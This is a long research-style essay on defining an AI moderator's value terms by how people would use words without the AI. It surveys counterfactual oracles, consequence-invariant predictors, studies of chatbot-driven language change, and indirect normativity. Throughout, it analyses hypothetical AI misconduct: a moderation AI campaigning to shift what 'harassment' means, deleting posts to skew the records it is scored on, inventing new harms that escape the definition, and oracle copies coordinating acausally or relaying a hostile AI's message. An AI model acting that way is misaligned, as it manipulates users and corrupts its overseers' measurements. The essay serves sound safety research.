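In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) lists several problems that erasure doesn't solve. One is that a hostile agent, such as another AI or an unfriendly government, may gain control of the oracle's reward. The oracle predicts what the automatic system will record in an erasure event. If a hostile AI would control those records, the most accurate prediction is whatever that AI would put in them. The operators read this prediction when no erasure has happened, so the hostile AI has in effect sent them a message.

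Such an AI would have to care about a world other than its own, since it would be working in the erased world to affect the actual one. Some AIs might do this and others might not, so the risk depends on the probability the oracle assigns to each kind.

Limiting the length of the answers reduces the danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. A probability with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so it cannot contain a computer program or a persuasive essay. But they warn that individually safe answers can be dangerous in combination, and 1,000 such probabilities carry as much information as a few paragraphs of text.

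A short answer can also do harm by being wrong. A rival AI that benefits from the narrow meaning of "harassment" could do such harm by changing the answer from 0.2 to 0.9, without hiding a message in it. Protecting a value term therefore depends more on securing the survey and its records than on keeping the answers short.

### Extending the idea to an AI that acts

The counterfactual oracle only answers questions, and only those that a machine can score later. This narrow class of AI excludes a moderation AI, which has to act.

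Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, widens the class in two ways. He first shows that the oracle doesn't need a reward. A system that predicts the next item in a series of observations can do the same job if the record contains a special marker after each erasure. When the operators add the marker and ask for the next observation, the system predicts what would follow if nobody read its prediction.

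They can also ask without the marker and compare the two predictions. The difference shows how much publication could change the outcome. For the company in the example, an accurate system would give 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it. A designer could use this comparison to find which value terms are most affected by forecasts about them.

Armstrong then considers an AI that takes actions and has to ignore one particular route of influence. The AI chooses the action a that maximises

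Σᵢ P(b = βᵢ | â, h) × E[S | b = βᵢ, a, h]

Here b is the part of the world that the AI must not exploit, and its possible values are βᵢ. The default action is â, the history is h, and E[S | …] is the expected score. The AI evaluates each action as if b had come about through the default action. Every value of b that is possible after the default action must also be possible after every other action, because otherwise some of the expected scores are undefined.

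For the moderation AI, b is the meaning of "harassment", and the AI again loses 1 by campaigning. Armstrong notes that this construction is essentially the same as the earlier uninfluenceable designs, so it also needs an estimate of how people would have used the word after the default action. Erasure events could provide evidence for that estimate, though no faster than before.

### Supervised learning on random episodes

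Dai's post interprets a counterfactual oracle as a supervised learner that keeps learning after launch. A supervised learner receives inputs with correct answers, called labels, and adjusts itself to bring its own answers closer to the labels. In this interpretation, an erasure event is the selection of an episode for training. The label must come from a process that the oracle's answer can't influence.

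Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described the random selection in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A case is selected for training only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the selection, it can't behave differently in the cases used for training. Good behaviour in training is then evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This isn't true when developers train a system on old data and then release it into a changed world.

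A five-year question weakens this guarantee because the latest labels belong to answers the system gave five years earlier. The system is therefore always learning from an older state of the language and the platform.

In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the oracle could in principle influence the physical system that produces the labels, and that making this system hard to manipulate would be as difficult as confining the AI. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network to reduce its error, doesn't select for such manipulation. He saw the risk as training that happens to produce a model with a goal of its own.

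Dai partly agreed but thought the problem was harder than it first appeared. A model that tries to bring its answer close to the label behaves just like one that tries to lower the error the grading system records, as long as neither can tamper. Even the first model could reduce its error by changing the label, which for a value term means changing what people say in the survey. The designer needs a model that reduces its error while ignoring any influence it has on the label, and Dai doubted that training would naturally produce one.

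The oracle must also optimise only for the current question. One commenter described a training method that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and randomises its parameters when it fails. Each step depends only on the latest episode, but a model that makes later episodes easier is more likely to be kept. Christiano answered that most commonly used methods are known to optimise each episode separately, at least roughly. A company can still recreate the problem manually if it keeps a forecasting model while its scores are good and replaces it when they fall.

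### Predictions chosen for what they imply

An oracle that cares only about the current question can still have a reason to manipulate people if it treats its choice as evidence about what other oracles do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls such an oracle acausal. If it reasons this way, its past and future copies probably do too. It might therefore give a slightly less accurate answer than it could, because each copy that does so makes the others' predictions easier to get right.

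According to the post, this is most likely when the oracle expects more questions before the current one resolves. Over five years, the operators might ask thousands. No single answer would change how people use "harassment", but thousands of answers that all favour one sense of the word might. Each answer would then have helped make the January forecast more accurate.

In reply, the post expresses the hope that training will produce oracles that each consider only what their own answer causes. Training gives no way to check this, because an intelligent acausal oracle would give the same answers as a causal one until it could gain by answering differently.

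A shared erasure event offers better protection because it also hides the later answers. The copies then can't influence how people use the word in the only world where they earn a score. This protection doesn't cover another company's oracle with its own erasure events. Two such oracles could each use their published answers to improve the other's score, if each expects the other to reason in the same way.

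### Predictors trained to ignore their own effects

More recent work tries to obtain an indifferent predictor without erasing anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events but has no goals in the world. The paper acknowledges that even an honest predictor can influence what it predicts. If several predictions would each come true once published, the system can choose among them.

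*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the central component, the Predictor, which estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed set of data. Its training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the process may reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause after release. This rules out even choosing between saved versions by measuring their errors in use. Later observations of the answers' effects can enter the data for a new training run but can't feed back into the current one.

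Their safety argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors. Few of the possible Predictors make such errors, and training gives no signal that favours them. The paper proves, under stated conditions, that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some Predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. The bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but their guarantee covers only a single Predictor. They leave interactions between several Predictors to future work, and counterfactual oracles also have trouble when several interact.

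The design suits questions about usage in one respect, because its data distinguish the claim that a post is harassment from the fact that a particular person called it harassment on a particular date. A value term's meaning depends on facts of the second kind. *AI Safety* (2026) describes using such a Predictor to forecast the consequences of another system's proposed actions before anyone permits them. In this role, the Predictor could estimate how an explanation would affect people's use of "harassment" before the moderation AI published it.

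When several answers would come true if published, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with criteria that people can inspect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, wants to remove the choice. He describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, so choosing which one to announce also sets her chance of success.

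Heitzig proposes that the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities that meets two conditions. Whichever part of the set people act on, the resulting probability lies within the set, and every probability in the set can come about in this way. He proves that such a set always exists. In simple cases, it is the range between the probability if the oracle gave no answer and the probability given by a self-confirming prediction.

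He also criticises the counterfactual question itself. It asks for a prediction about a world where nobody read the answer, but someone who has read the answer doesn't live in that world. This is a good objection to using a counterfactual oracle for forecasts, since the founder wants to know what will happen now that she and her investors have read the answer. But it doesn't count against using one to define a value term, because the designer wants to know how people would have used the word without the AI.

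The designer should therefore ask the Predictor how people would use "harassment" if no AI published anything about it. No erasure has produced examples of such a world, so the Predictor has to infer the answer from its data. Consequence-invariant training removes the Predictor's reward for changing how people talk. But once its answers are public, they influence what people post, and those posts go into the next Predictor's data.

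## Estimating usage without AI from data that AI has shaped

A survey can only record how people use "harassment" today, not how they would use it if the AI had never acted. While the AI is new, a designer can roughly estimate that usage by surveying people who have never dealt with it. After a few years, most people will have read its explanations or talked with someone who has, so no clean comparison group will be left. Withholding the AI's answers at random could create one, but only slowly. Until then, the designer has to infer usage without the AI from data the AI has helped shape.

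Researchers who study how chatbots affect language have the same problem. To find out how much chatbots have changed writing and speech, they first have to estimate how people would have written and spoken without chatbots. This intermediate step in their work is the estimate that a counterfactual anchor needs.

### Continuing the earlier trend

The simplest method is to take usage from before the AI and assume that it would have gone on changing in the same way. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They collected 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024 and counted what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. ChatGPT came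 out in November 2022, so they predicted the shares for 2024 from 2021 and 2022 alone:

expected share in 2024 = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

Here p is the actual share in the given year. If a word's share rose between 2021 and 2022, the formula continues the rise for two more years. If it fell, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as the formula predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, so if nothing else caused the rise, language models helped write at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained any word from a group. A group of 291 rare words gave 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4%. They conclude that language models helped write at least 13.5% of all abstracts from 2024, and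 at least 41% of abstracts from China on computational topics.

Kobak and colleagues also ran the calculation for earlier years, when no chatbot could have caused an excess. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its predicted share by more than 1 percentage point. In the pandemic years, words such as "covid" and "lockdown" exceeded their predicted shares by up to 6 points. The method therefore works in ordinary years and fails when a large event changes what people write about. The researchers could distinguish the pandemic's effect from that of chatbots because the pandemic brought in words for new subjects, while almost all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic.

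A follow-up used a longer run of data. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, fitted a straight line to each word's monthly share from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to the end of 2025. They treated the actual share as a mixture:

actual share = (1 − β) × human share + β × model share

β is the proportion of papers that a language model helped to write, the human share is how often the word appears in papers without such help, and the model share is how often it appears in papers with it. Nobody can observe the model share, but it can't exceed 1, and this gives

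β ≥ (actual share − human share) / (1 − human share)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the line predicted 33%. The proportion β was therefore at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. The estimate rises to 89% when it uses a large group of words, and full papers instead of abstracts.

If we know which texts an AI helped to write, we can solve the equation for the share of unassisted texts that use a word, but the result is unreliable when most text is AI-assisted. Suppose a word appears in 95% of papers, including all of those that a model helped to write. If β, the AI-assisted share of papers, is 0.89, the word appears in 0.06 / 0.11, or about 55%, of unassisted papers. If β is 0.91, the result is 0.04 / 0.09, or about 44%, so a two-point error in β changes the estimate by about ten points. Even with β exactly right, the estimate would describe how people write without assistance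 in a world full of chatbots, and they may have picked up the word from one.

The trend method can be applied to a value term such as "harassment". Suppose yearly surveys found that 80% of people used the word in its broad sense in 2019, and that the share fell by one point a year to 77% in 2022. If that trend had continued, the share would be 73% in 2026. If a 2026 survey finds 60%, the gap is 13 points. The AI accounts for the whole gap only if nothing else that affects usage changed after 2022. A court ruling, a famous case or a new kind of abuse could also have narrowed the word's use.

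Kobak and colleagues' formula would be a poor choice here because it never extrapolates a decline. It would predict 77% for 2024, while the trend gives 75%. They wanted to avoid overstating a rise, so an expectation that was too high did no harm. A designer who used the formula here would attribute two percentage points of ordinary decline to the AI.

The forecast also gets less certain with distance. If each survey typically misses by 1 point, the formula Holzwarth and colleagues use for their lines gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the 2023 prediction and about 2.7 for the 2026 one. Those figures hold only if the line stays straight. Holzwarth and colleagues say this gets harder to believe with each year after ChatGPT's release, because some people copy its style, others deliberately avoid it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. They think both effects are still small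 compared with that of direct editing.

A designer can check the method as Kobak and colleagues did, by predicting usage in years before the AI existed. For example, the designer could forecast 2019 from the years up to 2015. If such forecasts usually miss by 2 points, a gap of 13 points needs an explanation, but if they usually miss by 10, the gap may just be forecast error.

### Comparing words, and comparing people

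A further drawback of written text is that a rise in a word's frequency doesn't show who chose the word. This matters for value terms because only words that people have adopted as their own count as usage, and Kobak and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish these from words that a language model inserted.

Speech is better than writing for separating people's own word choices from AI-written text. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers from machine-learning conferences with 1,000 talks. Words that language models use unusually often, such as "significant", had become more common in both, though the effect on speech was only beginning to show. But conference speakers often read from notes, which a chatbot may have edited.

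In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted podcast conversations. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours and runs to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found words that it neither overuses nor underuses and whose popularity had followed a similar course in the six years before ChatGPT's release. They then averaged these words, weighting them to match the favoured word's history as closely as possible. This average, called a synthetic control, estimates how popular the favoured word would have been without ChatGPT.

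In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after the release. The researchers repeated the calculation for 100 comparison words, and none departed as far from its own control. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The researchers also ran the analysis as if the release had happened in each of 28 earlier months, and found no such acceleration.

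The synthetic control accurately estimates how people would have spoken without ChatGPT only if ChatGPT didn't affect how often they used the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues say they can't guarantee this, because a chatbot may shift the whole language. They add that their main finding would still hold, since the favoured words would still have gained on the others. But the designer of an anchor needs the estimate of usage without the AI, and that estimate is wrong if ChatGPT changed the use of the comparison words too.

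The later decline of "delve" makes the inference harder. Its use began to fall in mid-2024, and by the last six months of the data it was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts. Newspapers and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer models had largely stopped using it. As its use fell, it must have matched the control at some point, even though chatbots were then influencing speakers both toward and away from the word. So even if a value term's usage exactly matches its old trend, that match may still be a result of the AI's influence.

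None of this compares people exposed to chatbots with people who weren't. The podcast categories come closest, because their hosts probably differ in how much they use chatbots. "Delve" rose by about 31% in business podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts. But sports hosts differ from the others in many ways besides chatbot use, and some sports hosts use chatbots too.

A comparison group that was itself partly exposed to AI can be misleading, as the data of Holzwarth and colleagues show. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers containing at least one word from their list rose from 79% to 95% in countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and from 92% to 96% in countries where most are. Someone who assumed that language models hadn't affected the second group would attribute 12 points (16 − 4) of the first group's rise to them. Yet Holzwarth and colleagues estimate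 that models helped with 37% of the second group's papers in 2025, so models also caused part of that group's rise. The second group also started at 92%, so its share could rise by at most 8 points.

Random assignment removes such differences. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used only one word, chosen at random, from each of several pairs such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is strong evidence that one conversation changes which word people choose for the next few minutes. The experiment can't show how people would talk after years without chatbots, because none of the participants had lived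 that way.

### How little a comparison group settles

Suppose that in 2026 half of all speakers have never dealt with the moderation AI, directly or through other people, and that 74% of this half, or 37% of all speakers, use the broad sense of "harassment". Nobody can observe how the other half would have used the word without the AI. Without further assumptions, the share of all speakers who would have used the broad sense without the AI could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the other half would have used it, to 37 + 50 = 87%, if all of them would have.

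Even this range assumes that the unexposed half is truly unexposed, and it widens as the AI spreads. If only a tenth of speakers remain unexposed and the share among them is still 74%, the no-AI share could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

Any narrower answer requires an assumption about the exposed half. If people had been exposed to the AI at random, the designer could use 74% for everybody. In practice, people who deal with a moderation system are more likely to have reported abuse or been accused of it, and may have used the word differently all along. Surveys from before the launch might show that the two halves never differed by more than 10 points. If the designer assumes that this would have continued without the AI, the exposed half would have been between 64% and 84%, which puts the no-AI share between 69% and 79%.

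The precision the designer needs depends on the anchor. If the rule is that "harassment" keeps its broad meaning as long as more than half of speakers use it that way, a range from 69% to 79% is precise enough, but a range from 37% to 87% isn't.

The comparison is unsound if the two halves' usage was already diverging before the launch, or if the unexposed half starts to adopt the AI's phrases, because it is then no longer unexposed. Both signs are fairly easy to look for. Yakura and colleagues simulated a population in which one speaker, like a chatbot, never changes its preferred word. When this speaker had many connections, as a chatbot with millions of users does, its word reached people who had never had contact with it.

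### Word frequency and word meaning

The percentages in these calculations describe which sense people give a word, whereas Kobak, Holzwarth, Yakura and their colleagues all counted how often people use a word at all. A word's meaning can change while its frequency stays the same. Suppose that out of every million posts, 100 call something harassment, and that 60 of these are about pile-ons and 40 about threats. A few years later the word count is still 100, but 20 of the posts are about pile-ons and 80 about threats.

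A word's frequency can also change while its meaning stays the same. If pile-ons become twice as common, people will write "harassment" more often without meaning anything new by it. In this respect "harassment" is more like "covid" than "delve", because its frequency follows events.

The experiment with pictures doesn't show a change of meaning either. Participants who switched from "cup" to "mug" chose another label for the same object, and would presumably have agreed with everyone else about which objects are cups. The moderation AI's campaign, by contrast, has to make people stop applying a word to cases they used to apply it to. These studies don't show whether that is harder or easier than changing a label. It may be harder because people have reasons for calling a pile-on harassment and few reasons for preferring "cup", but it may be easier if the AI is the one that tells them what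 the rules cover.

To measure meaning, researchers have to ask about the same cases each time and track how people judge them. The survey of 200 described incidents, suggested earlier for scoring an oracle, would do this if a new sample of people answered it every year. Both methods described so far could then use these judgments instead of word counts. The surveys have to start well before the AI is introduced, because estimating a trend takes several years of data and researchers can't collect past judgments later.

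### Modelling how people change

A designer could model the process that produces a trend instead of extending the trend. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* does this for users' preferences. It uses random recommendations as a baseline, to stand in for an ideal case in which people could see all the content and choose for themselves. The paper calls the resulting changes in preferences "natural preference shifts".

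Their model learns from logs in which a user, at each step, sees a list of items and picks one. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers assume a rule that links a preference to the probability of each choice. They then train a neural network to estimate the user's next preference from everything the user has seen and picked so far. They adjust the network until its estimates, put through the rule, predict the actual choices. With the trained network, they can simulate how the same users would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed, including a random one.

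They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Simulated users with certain preferences are more predictable, and a recommender gains by shifting users towards those preferences. The table gives the cumulative scores of two recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to do well over the long run. One maximises engagement alone, while the other also has to choose items that users would have liked with their initial and natural preferences.

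| Score judged by | Engagement only | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender was the better one by the standards people held after it had influenced them, but worse than useless by the standards they would have held without it.

These scores come from the true preferences. The researchers also used the learned model to train and evaluate new versions of both recommenders. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it overrated the version that maximised engagement alone, scoring it 1.48 on natural preferences when its true score was −1.83. An absolute limit, such as a rule that no system may score below zero, would therefore not have ruled that version out.

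For a value term such as "harassment", the network would use what users read and wrote to learn how their sense of the word changes. The designer would then run the network with the AI's explanations replaced by ones drawn at random from earlier human moderators. This requires a rule linking what people mean by the word to what they report or post, and logs from platforms that handled the word differently. A wrong rule makes the model worse at predicting choices it hasn't seen. In the simulation, this prediction error was a good indicator of how wrong the rule was. But if no log comes from a platform resembling a world without AI moderation, the model may predict well on the logged platforms and still fail for that world. Real people also change for reasons the simulated users lacked, such as learning something new about the world.

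New logs help less the more the imagined world differs from the actual one. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) study what-if versions of a recorded sequence, such as how a patient would have done on another treatment. Once the imagined patient's condition cannot lead to any of the conditions the recorded patient could have entered next, the record at that step no longer affects the prediction. The prediction is then just the model's general expectation for any patient in that condition. Similarly, a log of how users argued in 2030 about one of the AI's decisions gives the designer little information about a platform where nobody made that decision.

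### Text from before a cutoff date

All three methods get weaker as AI text accumulates, and this has already ended one well-known record of usage. Wordfreq tracked how often people used words in more than 40 languages, drawing on books, news, subtitles, Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit. 404 Media reports that its creator, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it because generative AI had filled the web with so much spam that the project was no longer useful. Speer gave another reason in a note titled *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. Few people used to mind when others collected large amounts of text, but such collection now mostly serves to train generative AI, and people defend themselves against it. Speer didn't want to work on anything that others could confuse with generative AI or that could benefit it. A designer who wants to monitor a value term will face both problems, since people write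 a smaller share of public text than before and are less willing to share text that isn't public.

Text from before the AI doesn't have this problem, and several groups have trained language models only on such text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these vintage language models. They trained one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with about half as many parameters on 54 billion tokens.

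*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting a modern model to imitate the past gave unconvincing results. Extra training on old text helps with style, but later knowledge can still appear in the model's output. The paper concludes that only a model trained from the start on text of the period is sure to be free of anachronism. Training a small one on books from 1880 to 1914 would have cost about $1,440 on rented computers. It is not yet known whether such models can match the fluency and reasoning of modern ones.

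A model like this, with a cutoff just before the moderation AI's launch, could predict which of the 200 incidents people of that time would have called harassment. It could do the same for new incidents that nobody had thought of then, which a stored survey can't. Of the four methods, only this one can keep producing new judgements without using anything the AI has influenced.

Those judgements would reflect usage at launch, but the no-AI usage includes whatever people would have come to mean later. The model is unlikely to predict this later usage well. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as doubtful and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Predicting a few years ahead is much easier than predicting 96, but the model's training data would still contain nothing about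 the events that changed the word's meaning. The designer could instead train several models, with cutoffs in, say, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and compare their judgements of the same incidents. This would give a trend in meaning for years in which nobody ran a survey. Extending that trend past 2022 would be as uncertain as extending any other.

The obvious sign that later text has leaked into a model's training data is that the model has information about events after its cutoff date. Luo and colleagues wrote a test with 2,344 historical events that checks what information the model has about its own period and whether it has any about later events. They also had to train the model to follow instructions, which developers normally do with modern examples. To keep modern language out, they allowed only answers that used words found in the historical sources.

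That restriction keeps out new words but not new senses of old ones. For example, a modern text that applies the old word "harassment" only to threats would pass the filter. Testing the model on recent events wouldn't catch this either, because a model could get every question about the last five years wrong and still have learned a sense that spread during them. A designer would have to test the sense directly, for example by comparing how the model applies the word with how people applied it in surveys from before the cutoff.

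Dating the text is another weak point. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese, researchers used a language model to sort books by date. This is a reasonable shortcut for historical research, but in an anchor it would mean that a present-day AI helps determine which texts count as predating the AI.

### When the AI supplies the data

The moderation AI can change the records used to estimate how people would have used "harassment" without it, though it can't change that counterfactual usage itself. Suppose that of 1,000 posts about harassment, 730 use the broad sense and 270 the narrow one. Complaints about pile-ons often name the people involved, which the platform forbids. If the AI enforces this rule and removes a third of the posts that use the broad sense, about 487 of those posts remain, out of 757 in total. An analyst who counts the remaining posts will find the broad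 sense in 64% of them instead of 73%, even though nobody has changed how they use the word.

The AI's behavior also determines what can be learned from the logs. If it never tells users that a pile-on is harassment, the logs will contain no examples of how they respond to being told. Any estimate of that response from a model of how people change is therefore a guess, and it may be wrong for years without an error showing up in the model's predictions.

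Each of these distortions can arise by accident. If the AI's score depends on the estimate, the AI can also gain by causing them, as in the earlier case where a separate system mistakes a campaign for natural change. Deleting posts may take less effort than a campaign, and it looks like routine work.

The designer should choose the method and the sources before the launch, store copies where the AI can't reach them, and have people outside the platform draw the survey samples. It also helps to combine methods with different weaknesses, such as extending the trend from earlier years and comparing speakers who have been exposed to the AI with speakers who haven't. A court ruling after the launch makes the extended trend unreliable, but it affects both groups of speakers, so the comparison accounts for it. If the AI's usage spreads to people who have never dealt with it, the comparison becomes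 less reliable, but the trend from earlier years isn't affected.

In the worked examples, the trend gives 73% and the unexposed speakers 74%, so the two methods support each other. Suppose instead that only 62% of the unexposed speakers used the broad sense. A ruling might have narrowed the word for everybody, in which case the no-AI share would be about 62%. Or the AI's usage might have reached the unexposed speakers through other people, in which case the share would still be about 73%. Timing may help distinguish these explanations, since a ruling takes effect on a known date and usage spreads gradually between people. If both happened in the same year, the surveys alone won't separate their effects.

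## Whether usage in a world without the AI fixes the right meaning

Suppose a designer had a complete and accurate record of how people would have used "harassment" without the AI. The AI would still have to apply the word to the actual world, which differs from the imagined one partly because of what the AI has done.

### Cases the imagined people never met

Suppose the moderation AI sends users it has warned a polite private note after every post, asking whether the post follows the rules. An active user may get forty notes a day, and some of these users complain that the AI is harassing them. In the imagined world, the AI never sent any notes, so nobody there has had occasion to say whether they were harassment.

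The designer can't leave such cases out. If only things that people in the imagined world called harassment count, the AI gains by turning abuse into something they never saw. Suppose it can redirect pile-ons into a new feature in which users rate one another anonymously every day, and the ratings hurt the targets just as much. When the no-AI usage is broad, the AI can get 10 instead of 4, minus 3 for building and promoting the feature, which leaves 7. Its expected value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6, against 5.2 without the feature, so it gains without changing the meaning of any word. The opposite rule, that everything new counts as harassment, would make the AI suppress harmless new things.

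The designer could instead ask what people in the imagined world would say about the case, but somebody would have to describe it to them. "The platform sends safety notices to users who have broken the rules" and "a machine sends some users forty unwanted messages a day" are both true of the reminders. If 30% of the imagined people would call the reminders harassment given the first description, and 70% would given the second, then under a majority rule whoever writes the description determines whether the reminders count as harassment. An AI that writes the descriptions, or supplies the facts for them, regains the influence that the anchor was meant to remove.

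Accurate descriptions don't solve this, because the order in which people learn the facts can affect how they apply a word. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, imagines an island where all flying things are birds and the islanders call them "aves". If an islander first sees an aeroplane in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he says it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that not everything that flies is an ave. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always has.

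Similarly, people may classify reminders as moderation if their first one comes after they insult a stranger, but as harassment if it comes after a harmless joke. The imagined world doesn't determine which order is correct, since nobody there got reminders. Before launch, the designer could fix a format for descriptions and a rule for averaging over different orders. This would limit the AI's influence over the answers, though the AI would still affect which new things exist for people to judge.

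### Letting imagined people investigate

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, has the imagined person do the investigating. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's goal through a process that would work the goal out, instead of stating it directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function:

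U(w) = how good a person would judge the world w to be after ideal reflection

Christiano makes this precise in two steps. First, researchers record detailed data about one person's brain, and Christiano defines that person's way of thinking as the simplest programs that reproduce the data. The second step is to specify a simulation of that person in a simple virtual setting, with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they need. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the simulated person settles on. Nobody has to run the simulation, because its result is a mathematical fact and the AI can make reasonable guesses about it, much as mathematicians can estimate a number that nobody has calculated.

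This approach has two advantages for missing cases. The simulated person can use the computer to model the actual world and study the reminders from any angle, so the AI doesn't have to describe them. The AI also can't change the result if the researchers recorded the brain data before launch.

Christiano claims that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. One difficulty is that a program can reproduce the brain data and still behave unlike the person in a setting far from anything the data covered. Even a faithful copy might change greatly during a very long period of reflecting alone, and not necessarily for the better. And if the simulated person models the actual world closely enough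 to hear its inhabitants' arguments, the AI's campaign can reach them too.

Another objection is that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take control of the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *an argument against indirect normativity* agreed that this could happen if the AI's designers hadn't prepared for it, but added that many other AIs have the same weakness, whether or not their goals come from indirect normativity.

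The proposal also gives one person's considered view of what is good, when the designer asked what a value term means. The meaning of "harassment" depends on how a community uses the word. A designer could simulate a group and ask it only about the word, but after centuries of reflection the group might have a theory of harassment that matches nobody's ordinary usage.

Orthogonal, an AI safety research group, has proposed a method that requires less reflection from any one person. In a question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, somebody receives a file containing a question, works on it for a fixed time, and saves the answer in another file. This actually happens once. The AI's goal then depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question had been different. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, express this in mathematics, and an earlier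 post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, describes the central operation:

1. Find the question file in a mathematical description of the world, and split that world into the file's data and everything else.
2. Put a different question in place of the original data.
3. Work out how the world would then have developed until the end of the interval.
4. Extract the answer file from the result.

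The new question could be a description of the reminders. One answer could also serve as the next question, so a chain of intervals could carry out an investigation too long for a single interval.

Finding the files is the difficult part. A rule that extracts the right data from one world will usually return "garbage" from another, as the earlier sketch concedes. The hope is that the correct extractions will agree often enough to stand out from the failures.

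*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* explains that data with a causal connection to a person are easier to specify than a concept such as "diamond". In return, Orthogonal accepts the further limitation that the AI's goal depends on whatever that person wants. If the person in the interval wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would pursue diamonds. A platform that used QACI to define "harassment" could settle the difficult cases by choosing who answers.

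The person may also realise that the situation is imaginary. If the original file contained something arbitrary, finding a question about forty daily reminders there instead is good evidence that their answer will direct an AI. They might then call the reminders harassment because they want the AI to stop sending them, even if they wouldn't use the word that way in conversation.

### The same word for different things

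Even for familiar cases, a record of usage may not show what a word refers to. In Putnam's "water" example, what the word refers to also depends on people's surroundings, which would be different without the AI.

Suppose users say "feed sickness" for the headaches and dizziness some of them get after long sessions, and the AI has to reduce it. The users mean the underlying condition, whatever it turns out to be. In the actual world, the symptoms are caused by flicker in a display that the platform introduced to show the AI's notices. In the world without the AI, the platform kept its old display, and the motion of the scrolling page causes the same symptoms. People in both worlds say the same things about feed sickness, but they are talking about different conditions.

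If the anchor fixes the word's reference by its use in the imagined world without the AI, the AI will work on the scrolling problem and will not fix the flicker that is making people ill.

An obvious reply is that the AI should take only the criteria for applying the word from the imagined usage, and apply them to the actual world. Let c be the imagined people's criteria, written as a rule that takes a world and returns what the word refers to there. If w₀ is the imagined world and w is the actual one, the AI should use c(w) instead of c(w₀). Here c is "the condition that causes most cases of these symptoms", and c(w) is the flicker. Two-dimensional semantics, a group of theories in the philosophy of language, makes a similar distinction between how a word picks something out and what it picks out.

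Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual reward design already has this form, because it applies the imagined reward function to the actual state of the world.

But some criteria refer to other people, as in Putnam's elm example. If what users mean by "harassment" depends partly on what the courts say it is, an AI that applies this criterion to the actual world will follow the actual courts, whose judges may have read the AI's explanations. The designer therefore has to take the experts from the imagined world without the AI and the physical causes from the actual world.

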